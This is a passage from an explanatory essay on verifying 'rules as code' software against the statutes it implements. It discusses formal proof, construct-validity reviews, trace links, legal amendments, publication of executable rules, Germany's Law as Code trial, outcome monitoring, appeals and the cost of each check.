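the proof fails and the tool may offer an income of 201 dollars as a counterexample. But a specification copied from the programmer's own plan might require the program to deduct half the income of anyone who earns more than 200 dollars. The program does exactly that, so the proof succeeds.

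*Beyond silos* (Siclari, Lannier and colleagues, 2025) describes how lawyers and software engineers had to learn each other's terms for such checks while translating the EU's data protection regulation for banking apps. Engineers use "verification" to mean checking whether software meets its stated requirements, and "validation" to mean checking whether it serves its purpose. The regulation requires companies to answer people's requests about their data "without undue delay", but engineers need an explicit duration.

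The regulation also sets an outer limit, ordinarily one month. A bank could prove that its app always answers within a month, but an app that met this limit by holding every simple request until the last day would probably break the law. Siclari and colleagues would derive the duration from court decisions and guidance by the authorities. These are a better basis for the specification, but the proof still can't show that they were interpreted correctly.

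### Does the measure capture the concept?

The register is a proxy for care, so it needs a construct-validity review, which examines whether a measurement captures the concept it is said to measure. The reviewers need evidence from outside the program.

Suppose caseworkers visit 200 parents, establish who looks after each child, and find that the register is right about 190 of them. All ten mistakes concern the 20 parents who live apart from the child's other parent. The register is therefore a good proxy for most families but no better than chance for separated ones. The review finds this fault in the register but would never find the income fault, which has nothing to do with measuring care.

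Reviewers can also try a measure on cases with an obvious answer. This would have exposed the flaw in COMPL-AI's income test, which gives a perfect fairness score to a model that puts everyone in the same group. New York's Local Law 144 audits involve no such review, because the city requires only the calculation, not a check that the result captures discrimination in the job concerned.

Such a review has no natural stopping point. People can agree that the register misses separated parents and still disagree about whether a grandmother who collects a child from school has the child "in her care". Someone must decide what the concept covers before reviewers can show where the measure differs from it.

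### Links from code to law

With the earlier checks, an agency can learn that something is wrong, but not always where. Trace links help locate the error by connecting each line of code to the legal paragraph it implements. The Dutch research organisation TNO builds these links into its models of legal rules, as its *Rules as Code* explains. *Towards Translating Natural Language Normative Text into a Digital Twin* proposes a layered version of a statute that keeps the links in every layer, and demonstrates the method on an Upper Austrian tourism levy.

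An inspector can follow the links in both directions to find paragraphs that the code may have omitted and code that may have added something to the law. This check would have flagged the Colorado question that asked food assistance applicants whether they were beggars, because no paragraph called for it. It would also flag the instruction to count children by registered address, provided that the agency links its data queries as well as its calculations. It would miss the income fault, which is linked to paragraph 1, because a link shows what a line of code is meant to implement, not whether it succeeds.

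Links also help separate the law from an agency's operational rules. Digital Aotearoa, a New Zealand "rules as code" project, warns that government systems often mix the two, so operational rules sometimes contradict the law. An agency may have good reasons to use the register, such as speed or fraud prevention. If the code labels this as an operational choice, a caseworker knows that it can be set aside.

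### When the law changes

A program that matches a statute stops matching it when parliament amends the statute. Suppose the income limit for a benefit rises from 200 to 250 dollars on 1 July. The agency can't just replace the old limit, because a person may claim in August for a payment due in May. The program has to keep both limits and apply the one that was in force when the payment was due.

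Exceptions make this harder, because one law can override another and each has its own dates. On 3 December 2026, RegelRecht's developers changed their engine so that it applies an exception only if the version of the law in force on the relevant date contains it. Their tests include a fictional law that gains a new rule in its 2026 version. The rule must apply to a decision dated June 2026 but not to one dated June 2025.

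Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues think the 2020 version of OpenTaxSolver failed on the credit for low earners because nobody had updated the eligibility conditions. That version also let married people who filed separately claim the credit, although they were not eligible. The law made them eligible for 2021, so the same behaviour became correct without any repair. A tester who checked only the 2021 version would have missed the earlier error.

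Tests also need updating when the law changes. A test that expects the old answer will reject a correct new program, and a hurried programmer may then change the program to give the old answer. Metamorphic relations need less updating, since most of the 16 needed no change from year to year and the others usually needed only a new income limit. Libal points out that any manual step in an encoding must be repeated after each amendment, which gives agencies a reason to keep the code close to the text.

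Court rulings are easier to miss. RegelRecht has a tool that downloads and tracks legislation from the official database. If a court rules that "in their care" includes shared care, the statute's wording stays the same, so a tool that tracks the text would not detect the ruling. Somebody has to read the judgment, find the lines linked to paragraph 2 and look up the parents the old reading affected.

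### Publishing the rule that runs

RegelRecht aims to involve outsiders in this work. Anne Schuth and Eelco Hotting of the Dutch Digital Service, whose tutorial and position paper Colpaert summarises, observe that governments publish statutes but not the rules their systems execute, which are in "databases, spreadsheets and bespoke software". They propose that an agency publish its interpretation of a statute, article by article, in a format that lawyers can read and computers can run. The agency would then use that published version to decide cases.

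The last condition matters because outsiders could check the wrong program if the agency published one version and ran another. Under the proposal, the father could run the rule on the facts in his decision, and a charity could run it on a thousand invented families. A demonstration already lets visitors change a threshold and see who would lose an allowance. The engine also returns an explanation with each result. If the explanation listed "children in care: 0", the father would notice the register fault immediately, even if he had never read the statute.

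The project is still far from covering Dutch law. Its main code repository contains a couple of dozen laws, which the test scenarios run against. A separate collection holds about 22,000 files of downloaded legislation, but agreeing on how to interpret a law is much harder than downloading it. Colpaert adds that lawyers and programmers would have to review the same document, and that every change to a rule would need the same approval as a change to published policy.

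### Germany's trial

Germany plans to try something similar on a larger scale. Hesse (2026) reports in *Gesetze als Programmcode* that the country's digital ministers have approved a three-year trial called "Law as Code", which will begin in early 2027 and involve federal, state and local government. Lawmakers could model rules digitally while drafting them, for example as visual decision trees. Software would handle clearly regulated decisions, while people would still make those that involve discretion.

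The national trial will draw on a project in Thuringia that has used coded rules and AI to check building applications since October 2025. The state ministry says the project has successfully checked several dozen applications. "Successfully" could mean that the software finished the checks or that experienced officials reached the same results. The trial would provide much better evidence if officials decided a sample of applications without seeing the software's results, and someone then examined every difference.

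A presentation to the council that coordinates German public IT describes the aim as replacing many separate implementations with one uniform reference (IT-Planungsrat, 2026). This would save work, but it would also remove an accidental form of double encoding, because differences between the sixteen states' programs can reveal a mistake in one of them. The government could replace this check by paying for an independent encoding used only for comparison.

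### Watching the results

An agency can look for faults in its own decisions once a program is running. A chart of payments against income would show the income fault as a sudden $100 drop in payments just above an income of $200. A register fault would be harder to see unless the agency compared separated parents with others.

Checking a random sample of decisions by hand can catch common faults. If a fault affects 5 per cent of decisions, a sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one faulty decision. If it affects one decision in a thousand, the agency needs to sample about 3,000 for the same chance. The agency can reduce that number by sampling more heavily from groups for which the program is likely to make faulty decisions, such as separated parents, but it must already suspect which groups those are.

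The people who check the sample must also work from the statute and the facts, not from the manual the programmers used. A robodebt reviewer who followed the department's instructions would have approved the income averaging, while one who obtained payslips could have found debts as baseless as Deanna Amato's. Monitoring also misses people who never applied because they read on a website that they were ineligible.

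### Notice, reasons and appeal

The person who receives a decision often knows facts that no tester knows. Danielle Citron's 2008 law review article *Technological Due Process* builds on this point and argues that automation weakens two protections in American law. The public can comment before an agency makes a general rule, and individuals get notice and a hearing before an agency takes away a benefit. A programmer who distorts a policy has in effect made a new rule without public comment, and the person it harms receives a notice that can't explain the result. In Colorado's benefits system, programmers had encoded more than 900 incorrect rules.

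Citron wanted such systems to keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, and wanted hearing officers to explain how far they had relied on the computer. Both remedies would help the father. He learns almost nothing from a letter that reads "you receive 300 dollars". If it also lists "income 600, deduction 300, children in care 0", he can dispute the last figure from his own knowledge. To find the income fault, he also has to compare the deduction with the statute, and most people would need help with that. People who received Robodebt letters often didn't know what to dispute because the letters didn't warn them about averaging.

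In some areas, the people affected by a decision receive no reasons for it. Siclari and colleagues note that EU rules against money laundering give bank customers no right to an explanation when a bank reports their transactions as suspicious. A bank that encodes "suspicious" too broadly will hear few complaints, so banks need stronger checks before they use the code.

Private software raises a different problem, because the user may be punished for its mistakes. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues cite a 2013 US Tax Court decision which held that misusing tax software, even by accident, is no defence against a penalty for an inaccurate return. A taxpayer may first learn of a fault when the tax authority demands more money.

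Appeals mainly correct individual cases. If the benefit program underpays 1,000 parents and 2 per cent of them appeal successfully, 980 remain underpaid. If the agency quietly pays everyone who appeals, the fault may persist because no court ever rules on it. Agencies could prevent this by treating each successful appeal against a coded reading as a fault report. With trace links and an audit trail, they could find and correct every decision that used the same line of code.

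### Who can approve a reading?

Many of these checks rely on someone to declare a reading correct, but that person may not have the power to do so. A lawyer can advise that "in their care" probably includes shared care, and the head of the agency can tell staff to apply that view. If the statute lets a minister define the phrase, the minister can make the register the legal test. The father would still lose 100 dollars, but that would no longer be a fidelity loss. If the statute doesn't give the minister this power, the agency can use the register as evidence and let parents prove otherwise. A court can overrule the lawyer and the agency, and it can overrule the minister if the definition goes beyond what the statute permits.

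A signature is useful even when the signer's authority is limited, because it records who made the choice. But lawyers can sign responsibly only for code they can read. European technical standards have a fixed point of approval, the Commission's assessment, while the code in most administrations has no such point.

The German plans haven't settled whether official code should determine how the law is interpreted. *Law as Code*, from Germany's federal innovation agency SPRIND, proposes that the state determine "with binding effect" how software understands and applies the law. The OECD consultation, which SPRIND initiated, describes official code that leaves the law's interpretation unchanged. But official code must use some method to count the children in a parent's care, and if every authority runs it, that method will apply in practice until a court rejects it.

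SPRIND accepts that the project needs binding review and authorisation procedures and a constitutionally sound division of responsibility. According to *MMR publishes article on »Regulation as Code« by Johannes Felsner* (2025), Felsner, a German legal researcher, goes further, arguing that coded law can't be constitutional unless the legislature adopts accompanying measures. One such measure might be a provision that the legal text prevails over the code and that anyone harmed by a difference between the two can have the decision corrected.

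### What the checks cost

Some checks take a lot of work to set up but little to repeat. Tax experts had to help write the relations for OpenTaxSolver, but a single computer then ran about 14,000 to 38,000 tests of each relation in 15 minutes. Other checks take nearly as much work every time, because a person has to read a file or visit a family. The table lists the work each check requires and the forms of loss it can find.

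| Check | Part of the law left out | Content added | Open judgement fixed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | Yes, if someone compares it with the statute | Yes, if the code shows it | Sometimes | Lawyers' reading time |
| Double encoding | Unless both teams omit it | Unless both teams add it | If the teams choose differently | Another team |
| Lawyers' test cases | If a case covers it | If a case covers it | If a court has decided a similar case | Lawyers' time, again after each amendment |
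| Metamorphic testing | If a relation covers it | If a relation covers it | Rarely | Experts to write the relations |
| Formal proof | Only if the specification includes it | Only if the specification excludes it | No | A specification that lawyers can check |
| Construct-validity review | Yes, for a proxy | Yes, for a proxy | Yes, for a proxy or threshold | Fieldwork |
| Trace links | Yes, as a paragraph without code | Yes, as code without a paragraph | Rarely | Upkeep after every change |
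| Publication | If outsiders look | If outsiders look | If outsiders look | New working methods |
| Outcome monitoring | If it affects enough people | If it affects enough people | Sometimes | Checking files by hand |
| Notice and appeal | If the person knows the law | If the person knows the law | If the appeal body can decide afresh | Time and stress for claimants |

The agency doesn't pay all of these costs. Skipping the early checks saves it money and leaves claimants to find the faults through appeals, which poorer people are less able to pursue. Robodebt eventually cost the Australian government far more than checking a few hundred files by hand would have, but a smaller fault may never lead to a class action.

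An agency with little money should choose checks that miss different faults. For the invented benefit, a lawyer could write a dozen test cases that start from register entries, and the agency could print the income, deduction and number of children in every decision letter. The test cases would catch the income fault before launch, and would also catch the register fault if one of them involved separated parents. If none did, the father could still find that fault by checking the figures in his letter.
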